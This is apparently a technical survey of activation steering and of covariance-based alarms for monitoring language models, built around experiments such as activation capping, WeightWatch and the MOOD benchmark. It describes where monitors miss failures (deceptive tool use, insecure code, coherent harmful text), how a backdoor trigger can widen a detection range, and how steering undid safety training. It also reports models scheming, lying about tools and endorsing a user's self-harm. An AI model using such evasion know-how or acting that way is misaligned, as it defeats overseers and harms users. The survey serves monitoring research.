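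Conceptors use the shape of the region more fully, since they rescale an activation in every direction. Postmus and Abreu tested them on GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The tasks were simple functions of one word, such as giving its antonym or translating it into French. The steering had to make the model perform the function without seeing examples in the prompt. Conceptors beat plain addition on every task and both models. The accuracies for GPT-J, each at the best layer and settings, were:

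| Task | Addition | Addition, centred | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| Capitalising | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

The middle column shows how much of the advantage is unrelated to shape. For capitals, removing the common offset alone closed almost two thirds of the gap. The rest is better evidence that directions of variation matter, at least for behaviour as narrow as completing a word pair.

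Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues steered two Gemma models on sentiment, political leaning and depressive language. They measured how often a classifier scored the steered reply higher on the concept than the unsteered one, so 50% means no effect. On 500 new prompts, conceptors reached 68% and 72% for sentiment, compared with 56% and 61% for the better additive method. For the other two concepts, conceptors scored between 53% and 60%, still slightly ahead of the additive method.

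In the same study, 13% of the settings tried with conceptors were degenerate, compared with 58% for a crude form of addition and 30% for a difference of means. The researchers called a setting degenerate if its replies were on average more than twice as long as the unsteered ones, which usually meant repetitive text. The crude form of addition adds the concept's whole average activation, including the common offset.

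Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' results complicate their suggestion that conceptors keep activations within their natural range. The 13% is for blending the original activation with the conceptor's output. Replacing the activation entirely with that output steered more strongly, but 38% of settings were degenerate, more than with the difference of means. If resemblance to the measured region kept text fluent, full replacement should have produced fewer degenerate settings than blending. Staying near the original activation may explain as much of the stability as moving towards the region does.

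A forced-choice test also illustrates why a conceptor built from both poles of a concept is poorly suited to detecting either one. Before steering, Gemma-2-2B chose left-leaning answers 70% of the time. Steering with the political conceptor raised this to 84% and eliminated the neutral answers. The conceptor made the model more political, and the model's existing bias determined the direction.

### Many small regions instead of one

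The methods so far fit one ellipsoid to each behaviour. This is a strong assumption for an alarm that must accept all ordinary traffic. Suppose activations form two equal clusters along one direction, centred on −10 and 10, each with a variance of 1. The pooled mean is 0 and the pooled variance is 101. A state at 0 is ten standard deviations from the centre of each cluster, but its Mahalanobis distance is 0, lower than the distance of about 1 for an ordinary state at 10.

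Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, described activations with a mixture of up to 32,000 Gaussian regions. Each region has its own centre and ten directions along which its activations vary most. They fitted these mixtures to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and from Gemma-2-2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered broad themes such as film genres. Larger themes often spanned several regions. Of the 670 regions they checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

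Moving activations towards a region's centre steered the models well. On Gemma, its median score was roughly double that of sparse autoencoders, a popular method that splits activations into many learned directions. On Llama it usually helped too, though less, except at one layer. Writing the concept in the prompt still worked better.

Shafran and colleagues also tested how well they could control Gemma's answers using only the regions' centres, without the directions within each region. The centres alone worked equally well for facts such as which continent a city is on. But for the variable that tracks which option to pick in a multiple-choice question, dropping the directions cut accuracy from 80% to 39%. Some information that determines behaviour is therefore in small movements inside a region. An alarm that only checks whether a state belongs to a familiar region would miss such a change.

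Even a perfectly measured mean and covariance leave out structure that affects the model. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) drew synthetic activations from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as natural ones, so both sets had the same average squared Mahalanobis distance. They then passed both through the model's later layers. Natural activations generally grew in length, while synthetic ones tended to shrink. At the best layer of each of three models, this difference alone separated them with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997.

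The researchers explain this with basins, areas where later layers pull nearby activations together. Pairs of natural activations generally sat in separate basins with a barrier between them, while synthetic pairs usually shared one. As the synthetic states passed through more layers, the model treated them increasingly like natural ones. An activation can therefore be abnormal at one layer and partly corrected a few layers later, which would help explain why moderately strong steering often leaves the text intact. A distance alarm may also give different results depending on the layer it reads.

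The curved arrangement of natural states also affects steering. In four settings, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering along a curved surface fitted to the activations with steering in a straight line. Steering along the surface changed outputs smoothly from one concept to the next and kept them closer to what the model produces without steering.

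*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for a randomly chosen steering vector and a realistically initialised model, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals one produced by some prompt is zero. The theorem rules out only exact equality, so it holds even for shifts far too small to affect the text or register in a distance score.

### What else the reference set measures

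A region describes whatever its examples have in common, which may include much more than the behaviour. Xenos and colleagues tested this by building steering vectors for ten concepts from two kinds of dataset, one with a natural mix of topics and one deliberately skewed so that about 90% of examples came from a single topic. With the skewed data, a vector computed by subtracting means pointed mostly in the topic direction (cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 would be identical), and its steering score fell by 46%.

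Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, removes such nuisance variation by comparing classes. For each concept, it computes a scatter matrix, which is the concept's covariance plus the outer product of its mean's displacement from the average of all class means. It then subtracts a multiple of the other classes' average matrix from the target's matrix. The leading eigenvectors of the result are directions in which the target stands out more than the other classes, and the method keeps only the part of the steering vector along them. With the skewed data, the similarity to the topic fell to 0.07 and the method lost only 12% of its score. It beat every other steering method on all twelve combinations of three models and four benchmarks.

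Skewed examples would also harm an alarm, because harmless conversations about other topics would look extreme. The contrastive correction needs examples of competing classes, which are practical to collect for named concepts but not for unforeseen failures. Xenos and colleagues write that their directions would need a separate evaluation for use in monitoring.

The choice of dataset matters even among datasets made for the same purpose. Bodin and colleagues built refusal vectors from seven safety datasets, using the same number of examples from each, and measured how often each vector reversed the response of Tülu-3-8B, an open model with published training data. The rate, averaged over switches to refusal and switches to compliance, ranged from 73% to 99%. A developer could reasonably call a region fitted to any one of these datasets the model's refusal behaviour, but the regions would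 probably differ.

### Separation predicts steering, and also favours probes

Steering works much better for some behaviours than for others, and the overlap between activations from examples with and without the behaviour explains much of the difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that, across 36 behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering was more reliable when these two groups of activations were further apart along the steering vector, and when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions.

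*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. Steerability here means how much the model's preference for the target answer rises with each unit of steering strength. Its best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the group means divided by the total variance of both groups. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. The correlation was 0.74 when the researchers controlled for either dataset or layer.

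Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known feature direction. The ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered that direction, which suggests why the ratio predicts steering. However, the evidence from real models is correlational and comes only from multiple-choice questions. They did not test whether the same vectors degrade free-form text.

Their ratio adds up the variance in all directions, so it ignores the shape of the ellipsoid. Two pairs of clouds can have the same ratio even if one pair overlaps heavily along the steering vector and the other hardly overlaps at all. The ratio still predicts well despite being so crude, which is good evidence that group means carry usable information, but gives no particular support to the idea that the covariance matrix does too.

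Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that a conceptor's average gain, computed at each layer without labels, predicted where probes could best tell the poles apart. The correlation was at least 0.71 in 16 of 18 comparisons, and the two exceptions involved clinical text on which probes performed barely above chance at every layer. Depth may explain part of the correlation, since activations usually grow in later layers, which raises the gains at a fixed aperture, and probes often improve beyond the first layers too. Either way, the average gain helps a developer choose where to monitor, but it is not a way to evaluate individual replies.

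Behaviours that are easy to steer are probably also easy to detect with a probe, since steering and probing both depend on well-separated groups. This inference is much weaker for the Mahalanobis distance from one group, which gives little weight to any direction in which the good examples already vary widely.

### Fluent states can carry bad behaviour

Staying inside a natural region helps mostly by keeping the model coherent. *Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a similar account of steering, in which general capability declines as activations leave the regions made familiar by training. An alarm for activations outside these regions could usefully catch incoherent text, but it could miss harmful text, which is often coherent.

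Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model, the kind of generator behind many image tools, on one billion activations from ordinary web text. To repair a steered activation, they add noise to it and let the diffusion model remove the noise, which moves the activation back towards the natural distribution. They tested this by steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards several character traits, including an "evil" persona. At equal fluency, steering with repaired activations expressed the traits more strongly. For the evil persona, steering at strength 3 with the repair produced text as fluent as steering at strength 2 without it, so making the activations more natural also made it easier to get malicious text out of the model.

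In the open-ended tests of In-Distribution Steering, Vogels and colleagues counted a steering attempt as successful when the model complied with a harmful request, invented facts or favoured short-term rewards. The "in-distribution" region was therefore a region of unwanted behaviour, and the method kept activations inside it. In one example, Gemma-2-2B fluently listed symptoms that a user could fake to get amphetamines from a doctor. An alarm triggered by activations leaving that region would not have flagged this response.

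A developer could instead measure the region that activations occupy during acceptable behaviour, and some bad behaviour would then fall outside it. Finlayson and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has separate basins for refusing and complying, and that moving a single token's activation into the refusal basin can make the model refuse a harmless request. But both basins hold natural activations, and which one is acceptable depends on the request. Steering experiments also start from a behaviour researchers have chosen and collected examples of, so they can't show whether a failure nobody anticipated would fall outside the region.

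## Systems that steer and monitor with the same measurements

No published experiment seems to have tested dual use directly, though the test would be simple. Researchers would fit one mean and one covariance matrix to acceptable behaviour, steer a model with them, and report how well the same matrix separates good replies from bad ones. Several systems do use the same measurement for steering and monitoring, but it is usually a single direction.

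*TrajGuard* (2026) detects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It fits one Gaussian to benign activations and another to malicious ones, and measures the Mahalanobis distance to each while the model writes. It also draws a boundary around 90% of the malicious reference states and computes the smallest push that would move a jailbroken state across it. Such a push could steer the model, but *TrajGuard* uses its median size only to choose which eight layers to monitor.

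Other studies use a covariance matrix to steer or to monitor, but not both. Vogels and colleagues steer with a Mahalanobis distance, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses one, computed from 15 numbers per prompt, to detect attacks. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues steer with conceptors but train separate probes to recognise the concepts.

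### The Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to behave as a helpful assistant by default, but a model can drift from this character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used one direction in activation space to track and limit this drift. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

To find the direction, the researchers had each model play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under each of five prompts, which gave 1,200 replies per character. The researchers used another language model to judge which replies were in character, then averaged the activations over all the tokens of those replies. They also collected 1,200 replies from each model in its default character.

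PCA on the resulting vectors gave a leading direction that ran from bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the default Assistant very close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more simply, as the average default activation minus the average over the fully played characters. This makes it a difference of means, like an ordinary steering vector. The dot product of an activation with this axis, called its projection, measures how Assistant-like the activation is.

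The researchers tracked the projection in conversations with simulated users. Each model had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The projection stayed in the Assistant's range during coding and writing help, but fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three frontier models played the user. In one conversation, Llama's projection fell as a distressed user grew attached to the model, which eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

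The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's projection. A low reading therefore partly reflects what the user is talking about. An alarm on this axis would probably go off more often for grieving users than for programmers, even if both groups got good replies.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a low projection predicts harm. They created 2,750 opening turns in which a model played a character and answered a harmless question, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. Lower projections in the first turn were associated with more harmful replies in the second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 in magnitude, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies near the Assistant end rarely led to harm. Low projections were ambiguous, because an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant but differ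 in how readily they help with a crime. The projection may therefore be better at identifying safe conversations than dangerous ones. They suggest using it as a live measure of drift, but leave that to future work.

### A floor for steering is a poor alarm threshold

To limit drift, the researchers developed activation capping, which sets a minimum for the projection:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

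Here v is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, and τ is the floor. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and the activation does not change. If the projection is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ.

Lu and colleagues chose τ from the distribution of 912,000 projections from replies in the default character and in the other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. Capping had to cover several layers at once to be useful. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

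Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona. Performance did not fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers selected the settings using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts could be somewhat smaller. They also replayed several troubling conversations with capping on, and the replies improved. In the conversation with the distressed user, Llama recognised the signs of an emergency and suggested contacting other people.

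Steering and monitoring share the axis here, and they could also share the 912,000 calibration projections as a measure of normal spread, but sharing the threshold would work badly. The steering threshold τ is the 25th percentile of those projections, which Lu and colleagues note is close to the average projection of default Assistant replies. If those replies spread evenly around their average, an alarm at τ would flag about half of them. This is tolerable for steering, because a reply just below τ receives only a tiny correction. An alarm would need a much lower threshold, preferably set on default replies alone.

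The method also uses much less information than a covariance matrix, because it measures spread along one direction and ignores its correlation with other directions. Even the full set of persona directions that PCA found explains only 19% to 34% of the variation in ordinary chat replies, so most ways a reply could be unusual have little effect on the projection.

### Shared concept vectors

Lu and colleagues built their axis for one purpose and one character. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general method, which learns directions for any concept that a developer can illustrate with labelled prompts. *Science* published a later version in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, that version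 covered 512 concepts, and learning one took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

The method trains a Recursive Feature Machine at each layer. This is a classifier that labels a new activation x by comparing it with labelled activations z, using the distance

√[(x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)]

The formula has the form of a Mahalanobis distance, with M in place of the inverse covariance matrix. M starts as the identity matrix. After each round of training, the method measures which changes to an activation would alter the classifier's prediction most, and recomputes M to give those directions more weight. M therefore gives more weight to directions that help to predict the label, whereas an inverse covariance matrix gives more weight to directions in which normal activations hardly vary.

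The leading eigenvector of M is the concept vector. Beaglehole and colleagues steer the model by adding a multiple of this vector to the activations at every layer. They detect the concept by projecting activations onto one or more eigenvectors at each layer and training a second classifier on the projections from all layers. Steering and detection share directions, but the detector also has its own weights and threshold.

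Detection worked well on several benchmarks. Using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the method correctly classified 93.8% of HaluEval examples as hallucinated or not. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 65.2% when the researchers asked it directly. On the FAVA hallucination benchmark, the method scored only 68.4%, about the same as GPT-4o's 66.9%. Plain linear regression on the activations, combined across layers, scored 92.9% on HaluEval and 66.1% on FAVA, so most of the benefit seems to come from using activations rather than from the more elaborate classifier.

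To test steering, the researchers asked models to restate Python programs and steered the models towards JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the translations produced with this method's concept vectors the best. Linear and logistic regression came next, ahead of difference of means and PCA. PCA produced no valid translations. The researchers also checked 15 of the top-rated programs by hand. Fourteen ran and passed at least five test cases, and the other did so after they deleted a stray bracket.

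### Why the best direction for detection may not steer

Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that the same vectors can both steer and monitor a model, and draw two elongated clouds of activations to show why. The covariance matrix makes their point precise. Suppose two concepts have clouds centred on (0, 0) and (10, 1), each with standard deviations of 20 horizontally and 0.2 vertically. To move the first cloud onto the second, we add δ = (10, 1), which is mostly a horizontal shift.

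The direction δ barely separates the clouds, because a shift of 10 is small compared with a spread of 20. If the clouds are Gaussian, projecting onto δ gives an AUROC of about 0.64. The direction that best separates them is Σ⁻¹δ = (0.025, 25), which is almost vertical. Along it, the centres are five standard deviations apart and the AUROC is above 0.999. But moving a state along this direction would hardly close the horizontal gap.

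A developer with the two means and a covariance matrix could compute one vector for steering and another for detection. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues show that a conceptor already contains a similar detection direction. They prove that a centred conceptor fitted to both poles of a concept equals the average of the two poles' own conceptors plus two corrections. One correction reflects differences in the shapes of the two clouds. The other lies entirely along (R̄ + λI)⁻¹δ, where R̄ is the average covariance within the poles. This is the detection direction from the example, with the conceptor's usual regularisation. Extracting it requires examples of both poles, so it is a probe rather than a general detector of unfamiliar states.

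In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that steering and detection do not always succeed together. They steered four models on 11 tasks, using concept vectors from up to 200 labelled prompts per task. Instead of using one fixed steering strength, their method varies the strength at each layer and token. It calculates the strength by taking the dot product of the current activation and a second learned vector, called the sensing vector, and adding a constant. This raised average success on Qwen2.5-7B from 65% to 87%.

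With this adaptive strength, even a random direction steered Qwen successfully 72% of the time, compared with 32% at a fixed strength. Low-rank fine-tuning methods, which train small additions to the model, also steered well. But a direction that controls a behaviour can be a poor detector of it. On the detection tests, the directions from fine-tuning averaged 68% to 74% accuracy across layers and random directions 66% to 68%, compared with 93% to 97% for the concept vectors.

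The detection tests were fairly easy. They used balanced sets of prompts, such as requests for C++ code and requests for Python code, and at the best layer for each task even random directions reached 85% to 96% accuracy. Rare failures in live traffic would be much harder to detect.

### Directions from changes in the weights

All these methods need examples of the behaviour or concept. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) introduces WeightWatch, a method for fine-tuned models that takes its directions from the model's weights instead. A developer subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model. For each of two matrices in every layer, WeightWatch then finds the 20 output directions along which the change is strongest, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

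WeightWatch then runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between activations and each direction. If any token's similarity in a later conversation falls outside one of these ranges, it raises an alarm and widens the range to include the new value. It can also steer by removing the activation's component along the direction that triggered the alarm. Steering and monitoring therefore share the direction, and crossing the alarm threshold also triggers steering. The width of the range doesn't affect the size of the steering step, and the method uses no covariance.

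If normal conversations arrive in random order, the chance that the nth one extends the range along a given direction, by setting a new minimum or maximum, is at most 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions and 100,000 conversations, this limit is about 2.6%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear when a prompt contains a secret trigger. WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the conversations containing triggers in eight of nine setups, but only 67% in the ninth. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration conversations. Detection was much better with other trigger words. False positive rates were below 1% in every setup.

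Because the range is based on extremes, a single conversation containing the trigger can widen it enough to hide later ones, as the ninth setup illustrates. This can also happen during use, because WeightWatch updates the range even after an alarm. A developer would probably want to leave flagged conversations out of the update.

The steering experiments mostly undid safety training. Zhong and Raghunathan studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge or to stop producing harmful text. Steering one of these models recovered 77% of its original performance on questions about dangerous biology. On another, steering plus a short prompt prefix raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82%. Steering worked poorly on a third, trained to forget the Harry Potter books, although WeightWatch detected 91% of conversations about the books. WeightWatch's detection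 rate was lowest, at 36%, on the model that regained its biology knowledge through steering.

### When to read the score

A system that steers and monitors at the same layer has to read the score at the right moment. Suppose activation capping has a floor of 10. Four states with different projections then give these values:

| Projection before capping | Projection after capping | Size of the correction |
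|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| −50 | 10 | 60 |

After capping, slight drift and extreme drift produce the same reading. A reading of exactly 10 shows that capping took place, but not how much it changed the state. With In-Distribution Steering, a reading at the threshold doesn't even show whether the state had drifted, because the method also moves ordinary states to the edge of the region. Every state that can reach the edge then scores exactly the threshold, whatever it scored before. After WeightWatch removes a component, every state has zero cosine similarity with that direction. If steering adds a fixed vector instead, a monitor can subtract it to recover the original state.

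The simplest solution is to read the score before steering. With capping, this adds almost no computation, because capping has to compute the projection anyway. But when a method steers several layers, only the first reading is unaffected by steering. For example, the state that enters Qwen's layer 47 already reflects the capping at layer 46.

Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking drift at the middle layer, which comes before the capped layers in both models. Capping can still affect the reading indirectly, by changing the text the model writes. When they capped Qwen in a conversation that asked it to play an insider-trading broker, the projection no longer fell at the start. The cap could not have changed the middle layer directly, so the projection probably changed because the model was writing different replies. A reading taken at a layer before the steered ones therefore shows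 how far a steered conversation has drifted, but may not show how far it would have drifted without steering.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* controls steering with a score measured even earlier, at the last token of the prompt. The score comes from an unsteered state, but the method reuses it for the whole reply, so it stays the same even if the model starts to go wrong two hundred tokens later.

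### The size of the correction as a score

A monitor could instead record how far steering moved each state. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) includes a loosely similar score for prompts, which measures how much the result changes when the prompt is rephrased. The idea seems to be untested for activation steering.

Whether the steering correction could also serve as an alarm depends on the steering method. Capping at one layer applies a correction equal to the distance below the floor, which is all the information an alarm on that axis needs. When capping is applied at several layers, each correction covers only the shortfall that earlier corrections left or that developed after them, so a developer would have to test how to combine the corrections. Fixed-strength addition always applies a correction of the same size, so the correction carries no information.

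In-Distribution Steering would give misleading scores, because its correction can be large for a normal state and zero for an abnormal one. In the earlier example with a horizontal steering vector, the method moves a normal state 4.9 units from the centre of the region to its edge. It doesn't move an abnormal state at (0, 3), outside the region, because no horizontal step can bring that state closer.

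It is also unclear what the adaptive strength in Hsu and colleagues' method indicates. They trained the sensing vector to make particular replies more likely, so a large strength means that strong steering helped to produce those replies, which may happen with ordinary prompts. They tested the steering directions as detectors, but not the strengths.

### Reading at a later layer

A developer could also steer at one layer and monitor at a later one. The score would then describe the state after steering, which is useful for checking whether something is still wrong. But the alarm would need a reference set collected with steering on, because steering itself would look abnormal compared with an unsteered set.

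*Steering Awareness* (2025) models steering as a shift in the mean of a Gaussian with an unchanged covariance. Stronger steering is easier to detect. In 4,096 dimensions, typical Gaussian states have a Mahalanobis distance of about 64 from the mean, and most are within one or two units of that. A shift with a Mahalanobis length of 30 raises the typical distance to about 71, so an alarm calibrated on unsteered states would flag nearly every steered one. Real activations vary more than this, so the effect would be smaller.

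The model's own processing may also counteract steering. Finlayson and colleagues found that later layers can move artificial activations back towards natural ones. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) studied cases in which Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself after steering had pushed it off topic, for example towards body positions during a mathematics question. They tested only harmless topics, so it's unclear whether models also correct themselves when steering promotes or prevents harmful behaviour.

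To calibrate an alarm at a later layer, the developer would have to run the reference examples with steering on and fit a new mean and covariance at that layer. They would have to repeat this whenever they changed the steering vector or its strength. The statistics used for steering could not serve as the alarm's reference, so sharing them would save much less work.

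## How well covariance scores detect trouble when nobody is evading them

The best evidence on what a distance alarm would catch comes from studies that monitor models without steering them. Their results vary widely, partly because the bad examples often differ from the good ones in topic or format as well as behaviour.

### From image classifiers to text

Lee and colleagues made the method popular with *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which applied it to image classifiers. They computed the mean of the classifier's internal features for each class of object and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, then scored a new image by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest mean. Podolskiy and colleagues applied the distance to text in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021),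 using it to recognise requests that a dialogue system was not built to handle. *Revisiting JBShield* describes their results as state of the art. Both papers dealt with unusual inputs, but a request outside a system's domain is usually harmless.

No single method has replaced these scores. On images, the relative Mahalanobis distance is now common. For text, *NLP-ADBench* (2025) compared 19 detectors on eight datasets and found that none was best on all of them. Detectors that apply a classical outlier method to a language model's embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) consistently did better than systems built specifically for text anomalies. This approach is therefore still sound, but a developer has to test which outlier score suits the data. Even the relative distance is not a safe default, since a simplified version of it did much worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance in preliminary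 experiments for *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*.

### Seven failures left out of the training data

A monitor for unforeseen failures needs to be tested on kinds of failure that were not in its training data. Most guard models have been trained on large collections of known failures, so Feng and colleagues trained their own and left seven kinds of failure out of the training data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution, May 2026), is probably the later version of *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), which has the same first author. *Revisiting JBShield* describes an earlier benchmark of this kind, MAAD, which also had seven failure modes. Mahalanobis distance was the strongest method overall on MAAD.

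The MOOD guard model is a language model fine-tuned on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers added two OOD detectors:

- The Mahalanobis detector reads the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of each conversation.
- The perplexity detector measures a conversation's average perplexity under another language model, fine-tuned to predict safe conversations.

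The combined score is the guard model's score plus λ times the OOD score. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall (the true positive rate) on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the choice required no examples of the seven new failures. At their usual threshold of 1% false positives, and with Gemma 2 9B as the base model, recall was:

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
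|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding both detectors to the guard model raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. These averages cover eight test sets, one of which contains familiar unsafe conversations, and the guard model alone caught 90.8% of those. Across the other seven sets, which cover unforeseen failures, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

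With the two detectors together, recall stayed below 3% on three test sets: the two kinds of deception about tools, and the insecure code. The Mahalanobis detector alone did slightly better on them but still missed more than nine in ten examples. In the deceptive tool conversations only a few words are odd, so averaging perplexity over the whole conversation hides them.

As noted earlier, the Mahalanobis score helped most, in relative terms, on conversations far from the line where familiar ones lie. Absolute gains can show a different pattern. On Qwen2.5-32B, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain. Recall on sycophancy rose from 55.7% to 62.2%, a relative gain of only 12%, but the score caught about twice as many additional conversations per hundred.

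The scheming, sycophancy and controlling sets pair familiar prompts with bad replies, so they test for bad actions without an unusual input. Their topics match the reference set reasonably well, although the scheming replies include written reasoning about being tested, which ordinary replies probably lack. The other four sets have unfamiliar prompts as well as bad replies. MOOD has no matching sets of honest tool calls or secure code, so even the few catches there could be reactions to the format. Feng and colleagues did check that length and text complexity alone don't distinguish the test sets from the reference set.

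### Which model's activations the score reads

The Mahalanobis detector helped most when it used the guard model's activations at the last token, which raised average recall by 6 percentage points. Averaging the guard model's activations over all tokens raised it by only 0.5 points. Using activations from the pretrained model, before any safety training, raised it by 0.5 to 1.2 points, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens.

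Feng and colleagues attribute this to the guard model's training, which pushes information about safety into the last token. This weakens the case for sharing statistics with steering, because a steering region describes the activations of the chat model that writes the replies, and that model has not been trained to gather safety information at one token. Unlike the pretrained model, it has usually had some safety training, so its activations might fall somewhere between those of the pretrained model and the guard model. MOOD did not test the chat model's activations.

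The gain also varied with the base model and the threshold. Across six base models, adding the Mahalanobis score raised average recall by 2.6 to 7.6 points. In a separate comparison of thresholds on Gemma 2 9B, it added 12 points when the threshold allowed 2% false positives, but only about 1 point at 0.5%. The averages in that comparison differ slightly from the main results. A developer who needs a very low false positive rate may therefore gain little from adding the score.

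### Same question, different character

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, designed a test in which good and bad examples are much more alike. They fine-tuned models, called quirky models, to answer questions in one of two ways depending on a name in the prompt. With an "Alice-like" name, the model answers as accurately as it can, and with a "Bob-like" name, it follows a faulty rule of thumb that is sometimes right. The questions cover several subjects, including arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of sentences.

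The reference set contains only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contains only hard questions, with twelve new Alice-like and twelve new Bob-like names. Good and bad test examples are similar in topic, format and difficulty, so a detector has to tell them apart by the character or by what the character changes inside the model. When the prompts used only the names Alice and Bob, detectors could succeed by flagging any prompt that did not contain "Alice". Adding more names made detection harder on most datasets.

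*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* compares "online" detectors, which see only the reference set, with "offline" ones, which can also use statistics of the unlabelled test set:

| Model | Mahalanobis distance (online) | Best online detector | Best offline detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.816 | 0.852 | 0.936 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.791 |

These figures are AUROCs averaged over the datasets. An earlier EleutherAI write-up gives a higher figure for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral (0.871) and the same figure for the best offline detector (0.936).

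The offline detector, quantum entropy, first rescales the test activations using the transformation that gives the reference set a variance of 1 in every direction. If the rescaled test activations vary much more than that in some direction, a group of anomalies may be the cause. The score combines the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction in which the rescaled test activations vary most.

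A developer could recompute the statistics on each day's traffic. This helps when there are many anomalies of the same kind, as with Bob's faulty rule, but a single unusual failure would barely affect the statistics. The online figures are therefore the relevant ones for an alarm that has to catch a failure the first time it happens.

Average scores differed widely between datasets. On arithmetic, the average over all detectors was between about 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On questions about populations, it was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, which is no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for the two characters. On sentiment, it was close to 0.5 for both models. Llama's scores were low on some other datasets because it never learned Bob's behaviour there.

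Changing the formula made less difference than changing the dataset. Across datasets and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with results from local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are and uses no covariance matrix. The squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, divided by their total variance, mattered more than the formula. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that almost the same ratio predicts steerability, which is some evidence that behaviours that are easy to steer are also easier to detect by distance.

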